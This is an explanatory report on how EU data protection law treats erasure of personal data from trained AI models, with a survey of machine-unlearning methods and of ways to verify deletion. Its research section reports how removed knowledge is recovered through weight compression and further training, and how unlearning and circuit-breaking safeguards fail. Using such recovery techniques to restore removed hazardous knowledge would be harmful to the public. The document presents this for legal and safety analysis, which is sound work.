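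If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then anonymises it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the original breach does not affect it. The FTC's order did not let Everalbum keep its models by anonymising them. European authorities can still impose measures on the original training, and those the EDPB refers to here include erasing the model. The EDPB does not explain when an authority should order the erasure of a model that it accepts as anonymous. Because anonymisation can take the operation of an unlawfully trained model outside the GDPR, authorities have good reason to demand strong proof of it.

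Small amounts are also a problem with sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The Court of Justice has held that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. For a dataset scraped from the web, that comes close to requiring that it contain no sensitive data at all. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, offers a way to soften this, based on a 2019 judgment on search engines. In that case, the Court applied the ban to an operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

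A developer can rely on this only if its processing resembles a search engine's, it collected the sensitive data incidentally, and it could not readily tell what the data contained. It must also filter data before and after collection, test the model against state-of-the-art attacks, and filter and continuously monitor the model's outputs. The EDPB insists that this is not a general exemption. The comparison with a search engine is open to challenge, because a search engine directs people to pages that others have published, while a developer copies the pages and builds a product from them. Where the comparison holds, the developer's duty depends on what it is able to do, and the EDPB expects it to adopt better techniques as they appear.

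## What do data protection authorities accept as erasure?

If a model's weights contain personal data, Article 17 of the GDPR applies to them as it would to a customer database. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) lists six grounds on which a person can demand erasure: the company no longer needs the data; the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis; the person has successfully objected to the processing; the company processed the data unlawfully; another law requires erasure; or the data came from a child who had consented to an online service.

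A company can refuse to erase data under five exceptions, which protect free expression, legal duties and official tasks, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. None mentions cost or technical difficulty. The research exception comes closest, but it applies when erasing the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, not when the erasure itself is impossible.

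Legislators did allow for cost or effort in two related duties. Under Article 17(2), a company that has published someone's data and must erase it also has to take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell others using the data that the person wants it erased. Article 19 requires a company to tell everyone it gave the data to that the data has been erased, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

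| Duty | Result or means | Do cost and technology count? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the company's own copy (Article 17(1)) | Result | The text does not mention them |
| Do so "without undue delay" (Article 17(1)) | Result, with some flexibility over time | A company normally has one month to respond, and two more if requests are complex or numerous |
| Tell others who use data the company published (Article 17(2)) | Means | Yes |
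| Tell those who received the data from the company (Article 19) | Result, unless impossible or disproportionate | Yes |

Cost appears in the second paragraph of Article 17 but not the first, so a lawyer can argue that the legislators deliberately left it out of the main duty. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice also treated erasing exam scripts as destroying them. On this reading, the developer whose chatbot gives out a woman's phone number has to remove the number from its own model whatever the cost. If it has published the number, it also has to take reasonable steps to alert other companies.

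### Backups and anonymised records

Authorities have been more flexible in practice. During 2025, 32 of them examined how companies and public bodies handle erasure requests, nine through formal investigations and the rest through fact-finding. They contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 replied. The EDPB thinks that fear of an investigation may have kept some from answering, so those that replied probably comply better than average. Even so, almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as only "average", and 17 found organisations whose procedure for erasure requests was missing or incomplete. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in two years.

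Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Companies keep these copies of whole systems to recover from accidents or ransomware attacks, and editing a backup can damage it. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable. In that case, the company should keep a list of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores, "as much as possible". Some companies wait for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, for instance every month. Others replace the personal data in the backup with random characters.

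The EDPB has not settled how long erased data may remain in a backup. In its report, it says it may work on guidance about what "without undue delay" means for backups. One authority found it hard to conclude whether companies that deleted data in stages over long periods had met the deadline.

A chatbot answers questions from its weights all day, whereas a backup is used only if something goes wrong. This weakens the comparison a developer might make between a model waiting for its next training run and a backup waiting to be overwritten, even though the old copy disappears on a schedule in both cases. Keeping the woman's number for a month does her little harm in an unused copy but may do a lot in a model that strangers can question.

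Many organisations also anonymise records instead of deleting them, often to keep the figures for statistics. The EDPB counts moving data out of employees' reach and then deleting or "fully" anonymising it as good practice, so it evidently accepts effective anonymisation. Several authorities found that anonymisation was often ineffective. Some organisations had only masked part of a record or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some medium-sized organisations used stronger methods than some large ones, which relied on weak masking.

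Some organisations also confused erasing data with closing an account. They let people delete a profile or an app but kept the data in their internal systems. According to the EDPB, this confusion undermines the right to erasure. A filter on a chatbot's answers resembles a closed account, because it hides the information from the public while the company keeps it.

Penalties for poor erasure can be small. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring requests and having no method for handling them. A Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, partly for keeping data too long. Authorities may also close a complaint without a penalty if the company erases the data during the investigation. A company that expects few complaints therefore risks little by waiting for a complaint before it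 erases data properly.

None of the report's seven recurring problems concerns trained models. The authorities' views on those models come from guidance and from a few disputes, mostly about ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy. Twelve days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set seven conditions that OpenAI had to meet by the end of April for the restriction to be suspended. For example, OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used people's data for training and let people object, even if they had never used ChatGPT.

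Under the third condition, OpenAI had to provide a tool through which people could have false information about them corrected. If the state of the technology made correction impossible, they could have their data erased instead. The English press release from the Garante (2023) used the words "technically unfeasible", close to the wording of the FTC's order against Ring a few weeks later. But Ring's exception let it keep a model, whereas the Garante required OpenAI to erase data it could not correct. The Garante did not, however, ask for a sworn statement that correction was impossible.

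If engineers cannot find a wrong date of birth in the weights to correct it, they cannot find it to delete it either, and would have to retrain the model in both cases. It is therefore odd to treat erasure as the easier alternative, unless OpenAI can block the answer without changing the weights and have that count as erasure. The Garante did not define erasure, so it left open whether blocking was enough.

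OpenAI said it had introduced ways for people to have information erased if they considered it inaccurate, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante welcomed the changes, and ChatGPT returned. OpenAI now handles erasure requests and objections through a single form, which covers only ChatGPT's responses.

The Garante continued its investigation. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), made public that December, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled both at OpenAI's request on 18 March 2026, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reported. The court had suspended the decision a year earlier, and the Garante had since removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative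 AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The judgment gives no guidance on erasure. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), found that the court annulled the decision on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The alleged violations it left undecided included a failure to report a data breach and the lack of a valid legal basis for training. The case therefore did not test whether OpenAI's form did what the Garante had asked for in 2023.

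### False answers and the ChatGPT taskforce

Someone may want a chatbot to stop repeating something that was never in its training data. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation noyb complained about ChatGPT's answers to questions about his birthday. CPO Magazine reported that ChatGPT repeatedly gave different wrong dates without indicating that it had no clear source. The magazine suggested that one cause may be OpenAI's own filtering of personal information from the training data. If so, removing someone's details before training can lead to false answers about them, because the model guesses the missing details.

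Erasing a guessed birthday from the weights makes little sense, since the model may not have stored any particular date. The harm comes from the answer, so a filter that reliably stopped ChatGPT from giving a date would remove nearly all of it. ChatGPT still wouldn't give Schrems's correct birthday, but it would no longer give a false one that needs correcting. A filter is a much weaker remedy for the woman whose real number the model has memorised.

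Complaints like this one reached a taskforce that the EDPB had set up to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT. Its 2024 report contains the statement most often quoted against developers: "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, this could have far-reaching consequences for trained models. DailyAI noted that the taskforce also made OpenAI responsible for proving that its safeguards worked.

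According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the EU taskforce observed that OpenAI suggested erasure when the "technical complexity of ChatGPT" made correction unfeasible. The taskforce also called it imperative that people could exercise their rights easily. The Garante had allowed OpenAI to offer erasure in such cases a year earlier. The taskforce described its findings as preliminary, and its report did not decide whether the practice was lawful.

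### The CNIL's guidance on retraining and filters

The French authority, the CNIL, has given developers the most detailed instructions. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) announced its recommendations on people's rights, and the relevant how-to sheet is CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (English version, January 2026). Unlike the Hamburg commissioner, the CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, so people's rights extend to the model.

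Suppose the woman asks a French developer to erase her number. The developer should tell her whether it is treating this as a request about its training data, the model, or both. To find her in the training data, it can ask for the address of the web page where the number appeared. To find her in the model, it can ask for the prompts that brought up the number, and it should have its own list of test prompts to run. It also has to check that the number came from the model and not from a web search or an attached database. If the tests neither confirm nor rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised her data.

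If the model has memorised the number, the CNIL considers retraining without it the most effective remedy. A developer can collect requests and retrain periodically, but it has at most three months to deal with each request. Few developers will retrain a large model that quickly, so the CNIL suggests using filters until the next training run. After retraining, the developer has to give its customers the new version, if necessary under a contract that requires them to use it, and should encourage them to delete the old one.

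The developer may rely on filters for longer, even permanently, if retraining is disproportionate. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the developer's freedom to conduct a business, taking into account the computing power, staff and money that retraining would require and its environmental impact. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that properly informs users about the functions of public figures. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another example, an insurance model reveals how much a claimant received in a settlement, and the developer has to propose a solution.

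The CNIL accepts filters only if the developer shows that they are "sufficiently effective and robust", which it takes to mean that users cannot circumvent them. Few filters would pass if an authority applied this literally. The Court of Justice was far more lenient in *Telekabel*, requiring only that blocking a website seriously discourage people from visiting it. The CNIL sets no threshold, so developers cannot tell how much circumvention it would tolerate.

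To stop a system from producing personal data, the CNIL prefers general rules over a blacklist of people who asked for erasure. A blacklist can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot discusses every resident of a village except one, users may infer that this resident was in the training data and objected.

An earlier version, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), did not offer filters as an alternative to retraining. It told developers to consider retraining unless this was disproportionate, which depended mainly on how sensitive the data was. It also required developers that scraped the web to keep the address of every page they collected, so that they could tell people where their data came from. In the final version, keeping the addresses is only one way to do this.

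The final version also states that a developer that cannot identify the people in its training data does not have to keep the data just to answer requests. This follows from the GDPR's principle of collecting and keeping as little data as possible. But a developer that has discarded the data can neither look up the woman's page nor retrain without that page, so its duties are lighter. The Ring order similarly benefits companies that keep poor records.

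Unlike a Superfund waiver, a refusal under the CNIL's guidance does not stand indefinitely. The CNIL warns developers that they will have to grant some requests they can refuse today if methods for finding and removing data improve. But it sets no date for reviewing refusals and does not require developers to contact people whose requests they refused, so the woman would probably have to hear about the new technique herself and ask again.

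### Can the positions be reconciled?

The CNIL appears to allow what the taskforce ruled out, but the conflict is smaller than it first seems. The taskforce was writing about technical impossibility, and retraining a model is possible. A developer that refuses to retrain has to argue that the cost is out of proportion to the harm.

The GDPR allows that argument in one type of request. Developers that scrape the web generally rely on their legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require consent. Someone who wants her data removed then has to object, and the developer can override the objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds. The CNIL treats most erasure requests as following from an objection and takes the cost of retraining into account in this balancing. The developer has no duty to erase the data if its grounds prevail, but if they don't, it has to erase the data and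 the taskforce's statement applies.

The argument does not work for every request. Suppose a scraped forum post reveals that a man has HIV, and the developer had no legal ground for using it. The man can demand erasure because the processing was unlawful. He does not have to object, so there are no interests to balance, and none of Article 17's five exceptions covers the cost of retraining. The CNIL does not exclude such cases from its proportionality test, so its guidance for them is more generous to developers than the text of Article 17, and a developer that relied on it could lose in court.

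An authority could still reach a workable result by treating the man's case as a breach and being flexible about the remedy. Authorities can consider feasibility when they choose a measure, so they could order the developer to filter the information at once and leave the post out of the next training run. The developer would do much the same work as under the CNIL's guidance, but it would remain in breach until the new model replaced the old one. It could face a fine, and the man could claim compensation. This seems the better reading, because it gives the developer a reason to complete the erasure.

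The Garante's condition for ChatGPT is compatible with the taskforce's statement if erasure means removing the data, because someone whose false data OpenAI cannot correct would still get a complete remedy, though a different one. The condition is hard to reconcile with the statement if OpenAI could also meet it by blocking answers, because the company would be using technical difficulty to avoid both correction and erasure. The difference between removing data and blocking answers hardly matters for invented facts, such as Schrems' birthday, but it matters for memorised facts, because weights that still hold someone's data remain subject to the GDPR however good the filter is.

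None of these positions has the authority of a court ruling. The Garante's conditions were interim, the taskforce's findings were preliminary, and the CNIL's sheet contains recommendations. Developers won't know whether a filter can ever amount to erasure until the Court of Justice rules on it or an authority issues a binding decision.

Authorities agree that a company has to show what it has done. The EDPB advises organisations to verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and lists software that automatically records each deletion as good practice. Such a record is reasonable proof that a row was deleted from a database. A developer that instead filters a model's output has no such record, and has to show by testing that the filter works. The CNIL does not specify how many prompts the developer has to try, or how often the personal data may still appear before the filter counts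 as ineffective.

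## How completely can training data be removed from a model?

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to remove a person's data from a model, and accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate. Computer scientists have spent about a decade looking for methods that fall between retraining and filtering, which they call machine unlearning. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) divides these methods into exact and approximate ones.

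Training starts from random weights and processes the records in random order. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different weights, so nobody can require a cleaned model to match one particular retrained model. Exact unlearning produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the data would. Approximate unlearning only brings the probabilities closer to those of retraining, and many approximate methods come with no proof of how close.

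### Retraining all or part of a model

Full retraining costs as much as the original training run, and it guarantees removal only of the copies of the woman's page that the developer found and deleted. It may also be unclear which data to look for. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's images covers family photos or photos with the person in the background.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that reduces the retraining needed to delete a record, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards, with each record in only one of them, and trains a separate model on each shard. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. The 20 models then vote on every answer. When someone asks for deletion,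 the developer deletes her record from its shard, returns that shard's model to the weights saved just before the slice containing the record, and continues training only that model from there. The guarantee is the same as for full retraining.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had learned from only a twentieth of the data, which is too little for a hard task. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy drop to about two points, but SISA's guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

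The saving also shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight requests scattered at random over 20 shards affect about seven of them, so the developer retrains about a third of the models. Sixty requests affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. A developer can delay this by grouping the records most likely to be deleted. For example, if it expects more requests from people in one country, it can put their records in the same few shards.

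### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined how close to retraining an approximate method must come. For every set S of possible models, two conditions must hold:

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S) + δ

P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare cases in which that limit fails. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

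Suppose an investigator uses a membership inference test to look for the woman's page. Let S be the set of models the test flags. The test's false positive rate is the probability that a model retrained without her page is in S. If that rate is 1%, the first condition limits the probability that the test flags an unlearned model to e^ε × 1%, plus δ. The table shows this limit when δ is negligible. Its last column gives the highest confidence an investigator could reach after starting from even odds.

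| ε | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest confidence after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95% |
| 5 | No limit | 99% |

Unlike attack test results, these limits apply to every possible test, including those not yet invented. But "certified" means little without the value of ε. At ε = 0.5, the investigator learns almost nothing, while at ε = 3, a test that rarely gives false positives could detect one unlearned record in five. The certificate also compares the model only with a retrained one, so if a retrained model would still guess the woman's number, a certified model may guess it too.

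Guo and colleagues achieved certified removal for linear models, such as those banks use to score loan applications. The loss for these models is shaped like a bowl, and training ends at its single lowest point. Deleting a record moves that point slightly. The gradient of the deleted record gives the direction of the move, and the curvature of the bowl gives the distance, so one calculated step (a Newton step) takes the weights almost exactly to the new lowest point.

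The small error that remains after removal can still reveal that a record was in the training data. For example, a hospital's data may include only one patient with a certain rare disease. A model trained without her gives that disease a weight of exactly zero. If removal reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.001, the model is almost identical to a retrained one, but the nonzero weight shows that she was in the data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training to hide the error. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

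A model trained with differential privacy meets the definition without any removal, because no single record could change it much. Guo and colleagues accept this consequence. Bourtoule and colleagues do not, because they hold that forgetting requires a contribution of zero, and a differentially private model still contains a small contribution from each record. A regulator that accepted an ε of 0.5 after removal would have little reason to reject the same ε from differentially private training, because the weights expose the person equally little in both cases. The developer could then leave the model unchanged after a deletion request. Few developers would have this option, because most differentially private models lose considerable accuracy.

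### Why large neural networks are harder

The loss of a neural network has many low points, and where training ends depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. After a deletion, there is therefore no single new lowest point to move the weights to. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, names this property, non-convexity, as a key barrier to certified removal.

A Newton step also needs the curvature for every pair of weights. For a language model with 6.9 billion weights, that is nearly 48 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate them. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common adjustment, adding a damping term so that the loss surface around the current weights behaves like a bowl. Proving anything about such methods requires further assumptions. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova,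 Allouah and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including a smooth loss, known limits on its curvature, and a single best model, which practically no real network has.

Random noise avoids these assumptions but can ruin the model. The simplest method shrinks the weights until their length, treated as one vector, is at most C, and then adds noise to every weight. At an ε of 0.5 and a δ of one in 100,000, Koloskova and colleagues' formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 19 times C on each weight. No weight can be larger than C, so the noise overwhelms the weights.

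Their own method spreads the noise over many steps of further training on the data the developer may keep. Each step limits the size of the update and adds a little noise, while the training repairs some of the damage. More steps mean less noise per step, up to a point. The proof needs no assumptions about the loss, and in their experiments the method kept models more useful than earlier certified methods did.

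Some guarantees of this type prevent a method from being faster than retraining, according to *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026). Suppose a method guarantees that after 1,000 steps nobody can tell which weights it started from, whatever those weights were. The guarantee then also covers random starting weights, so if 1,000 steps turn a trained model into a good cleaned one, they must turn random weights into an almost equally good one. Running those steps from random weights is training from scratch, so the method cannot be faster than the quickest possible retraining. The argument applies only to guarantees that hold for every starting point, and certified removal does not require such a broad guarantee. A faster method has to use some knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

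According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), most unlearning methods that developers can afford to use on language models are local. They work from the finished weights and the data to be forgotten, without a record of the path that training took. Their results depend on that path, so the same procedure can have different effects on two models that learned from the same data in a different order.

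According to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), nobody had extended guarantees of deletion to all the weights of a language model by July 2026. The paper offers a weaker test for choosing among unlearned models, but does not present it as a certificate of deletion. It also checked proposed pass marks against a model retrained without the data, and that model failed the absolute ones.

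### Methods for finished language models

Developers who cannot afford to retrain mostly use gradient-based unlearning, which runs part of the training process backwards. An ordinary training step changes the weights to make a text more likely. Gradient ascent changes them to make the unwanted text less likely, usually with a normal training step on other text to protect the model's general abilities:

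w(next) = w + η · ∂L(unwanted text)/∂w − η · ∂L(other text)/∂w

Here w is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The developer repeats this step until the model stops producing the text. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but it doesn't guarantee that the text has been removed. If the developer takes too few steps, the text can still be recovered, while too many steps damage the model. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) warn in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that excessive forgetting can itself reveal that a record was in the training data. For example, if a model answers questions about everyone else in a village sensibly but responds to one woman's name with gibberish, the gibberish suggests that her record was in the training data.

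Other methods change the signals inside the model as it processes text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breaking, which trains the model so that harmful text produces internal signals unrelated to the original ones, while harmless text produces the same signals as before. RMU, a widely tested method, similarly scrambles the signals for a chosen topic. Both methods take about as little compute as gradient ascent, and neither comes with a proof of removal.

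Output suppression can also work without changing the weights. The developer can filter answers, block certain questions, or add hidden instructions to every conversation. Usually the only added cost is running a small classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) alongside the chatbot. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these measures.

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Works on a model trained in the usual way? |
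|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A new training run | Complete for the records the developer deletes | Yes |
| SISA | Part of a training run, rising with the number of requests; lower accuracy on hard tasks | Same as full retraining | No |
| Certified removal | Low for small linear models | ε and δ limit every possible test | Depends on the method; not yet for whole language models |
| Gradient-based unlearning, RMU, circuit breaking | A short period of further training | None | Yes |
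| Filters and instructions | A check on each question or answer | None | Yes |

Full retraining is the only method guaranteed to remove training data from a large language model already trained in the usual way.

### Recovering "forgotten" knowledge

Researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed, sometimes without further training. People often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.231 to 0.228, rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both values into 0.25 and cancels the change. According to *FIT to Forget* (2026), much of the unlearned information returns in a compressed model because rounding cancels changes in this way.

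A compressed model may also answer differently simply because rounding makes it less precise. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts an improvement on the "forgotten" questions as recovery only if matched control questions show no similar change.

Light further training has a stronger effect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on the biology and cyber questions in the WMDP benchmark. A modest amount of further training restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after unlearning with a method called RMU, and 30 points after a variant of it. Some versions recovered little, but unlearning had already badly damaged their general abilities. An accuracy test straight after unlearning would not have shown which knowledge was gone and which was easy to restore.

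*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several methods for removing knowledge from a model, and the knowledge returned under all of them after enough further training. On a recovery scale from 0 to 1, RMU reached 0.999 after ten passes through the training text, and NPO, a gentler form of gradient ascent, reached 0.820. The most resistant method reached 0.752. The paper concludes that the methods differ in how quickly the knowledge comes back.

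Further training on a removed subject would also teach it to a model that had never encountered it, so relearning alone does not show that the unlearned model retained anything. *Open-MMUnlearning* addresses this by giving the same further training to a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. Only faster relearning by the unlearned model suggests that it had retained some knowledge of the subject.

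*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains why removed information is so easy to recover. Most unlearning changes the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals and hardly affects the weaker ones. Further training quickly reverses these changes. Changes to the weaker patterns last longer, and a method that targets them made recovery harder in the paper's tests.

Newer methods have made progress in preventing models from accidentally recovering removed knowledge. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that compression and further training on harmless text raised its model's probability of answering correctly by at most 0.1 points. Further training on the removed subject remained the strongest attack against every method tested.

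A developer can accidentally bring forgotten data back. O'Brien and colleagues trained circuit-broken models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly failed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unrelated text did not restore knowledge removed by methods related to RMU, but a small number of related examples restored it fully, so the risk depends on the method. If the developer lowers the chance of the chatbot giving out the woman's number to one in ten thousand, that figure may no longer be true after a customer compresses the model or trains it on company documents. These experiments mostly concern subjects or groups of texts in models of moderate size, so they give only a rough idea of how easily one person's phone number would return.

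### Filtering the data before training

Knowledge is harder to restore if the model never acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some after removing documents related to biological threats. They flagged every document that contained enough terms from a list of key terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training documents. Another version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

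The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but no better than chance on one set of questions about biological threats. The researchers then trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than the models with safeguards added after training. Earlier researchers had undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia text did not weaken the effect of the filtering.

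Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, though the trend may not continue unchanged to models hundreds of times larger. The token-filtered models also resisted further training about ten times better than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

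O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped in that case, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence withstood further training combined with such a passage. The researchers concede that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting expert data. The public WMDP data and questions, which are only a harmless proxy, cost more than $200,000 to make. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

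Filtering training data helps with erasure mainly when the developer knows in advance what to remove. A developer can remove every string that looks like a mobile number before training, but it cannot know who will later ask for their page to be deleted. It can only exclude that page from the next model's training data. By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had described precisely what they removed, how much, or how they measured success.

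### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing information from a model does not ensure that the information is suppressed in its output, or the reverse. A filter can hide the woman's number while the weights still contain it, and a model retrained without her page may still produce the number.

One example of removal without suppression is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a recognisable Mickey. The model had learned his appearance from people's own photographs, probably including holiday pictures from Disney World. To prevent the output by removal alone, the developers would have to delete those photos, and perhaps other cartoon mice as well, and the model would lose much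 that nobody had complained about.

Removed information can also return through the prompt, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues gave the missing passage to models trained on filtered data. A developer that has removed data perfectly may therefore still need a filter. Someone who mainly fears that strangers will get her phone number may be better protected by a reliable filter than by retraining, as long as only the developer has the weights.

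In the 2026 results, the newest methods suppress data in a way that survives compression and harmless further training much better than the old methods did. This partly contradicts Bogen and colleagues, who do not expect technical methods to improve significantly soon. But longer-lasting suppression does not prove that the data has been removed, which a duty to erase it from the weights would require.

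### Unlearning and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and adds duties for general-purpose models. Marino and colleagues found six duties under the Act that unlearning might help developers meet, and in each case a gap between what unlearning methods can do and what the duty requires.

| Purpose | What unlearning could do | Gap |
|---|---|---|
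| Accuracy | Remove mislabelled or outdated records | Developers cannot reliably find them, and removing only some may backfire |
| Less bias | Remove records or patterns that cause it | Unlearning cannot add data about people who are missing from the training set |
| Protection against data extraction | Remove memorised confidential data | Removal can expose similar records; differential privacy gives stronger protection |
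| Protection against poisoning (planted records that alter a model's behaviour) | Remove the planted records | They can look like ordinary data, and most methods fail |
| Fewer harmful outputs | Remove dangerous knowledge | No clear set of records corresponds to a concept, and useful knowledge disappears too |
| Copyright | Make copied passages less likely | Unlearning does not undo unlawful training |

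These purposes require very different degrees of removal. A hospital that removes mislabelled scans from a diagnostic model wants better diagnoses, which it can measure directly. Approximate unlearning could fully satisfy that duty even if the weights still carry a trace of the bad scans. Where the duty concerns the data itself, the natural standard is closeness to a model retrained without that data, but Marino and colleagues note that measuring this directly is infeasible for a large model. Researchers use substitutes such as question sets and membership tests.

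Even perfect removal may not undo a copyright breach. EU law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining of their works, and providers of general-purpose models must have a policy to respect this. Marino and colleagues assume that a developer breaks the rule when it trains on an opted-out work, so later unlearning can prevent further copying but cannot cure the original breach. They ask EU lawmakers to confirm whether this reading is correct.

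## Can an outsider check that data or a model has been removed?

A developer that tells a regulator "we have removed it" may mean any of three things: that the files are gone, whether a single web page or a whole model; that its engineers ran a particular procedure, such as retraining without the page; or that the page no longer influences the model people are using. Proof of one claim is little evidence for the others. A company can destroy every disk that held the woman's web page while its chatbot still gives out her number, and engineers can retrain a model perfectly while a copy of the old one remains on a test server.

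### Are the files gone?

Computer security has a settled practice for deleting files. The main US reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Special Publication 800-88), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised for the second time in September 2025. It defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to data on a device "infeasible for a given level of effort", so anyone who uses the definition has to decide whose effort counts.

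*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the public draft of that revision, sorts the methods by how much recovery effort they withstand. "Clearing" a device overwrites all the storage that a user can reach, which stops people from reading the data through the ordinary interface. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable. "Destroying" it gives the same protection and also makes the device unusable for storage, for example by melting it.

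Developers often keep models in cloud storage, where they have no physical access to the disks. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may then be the only option. The developer encrypts the data from the start and later destroys the key, which usually takes a fraction of a second and leaves the data unreadable. This fails if someone stored the data unencrypted first, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

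The draft separates verification, which checks that the wiping tool finished, from validation, which checks that the wiping was enough. For example, demagnetising a solid-state drive may finish without an error and still leave the data intact, because such drives don't store data magnetically. Validation ends with the organisation accepting any remaining risk, so the guidelines describe a form of approximate compliance even for ordinary disks, with a stricter method for more sensitive data.

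For each device, the organisation should normally complete a certificate with the serial number, the method and tool, the name, position and signature of the person who checked the result, and how they checked it. Blancco, which sells erasure software, says the final version keeps the certificate and the distinction between verification and validation. An outsider can compare these certificates with a list of the company's equipment, but cannot do this with a sworn statement of the kind the FTC accepted.

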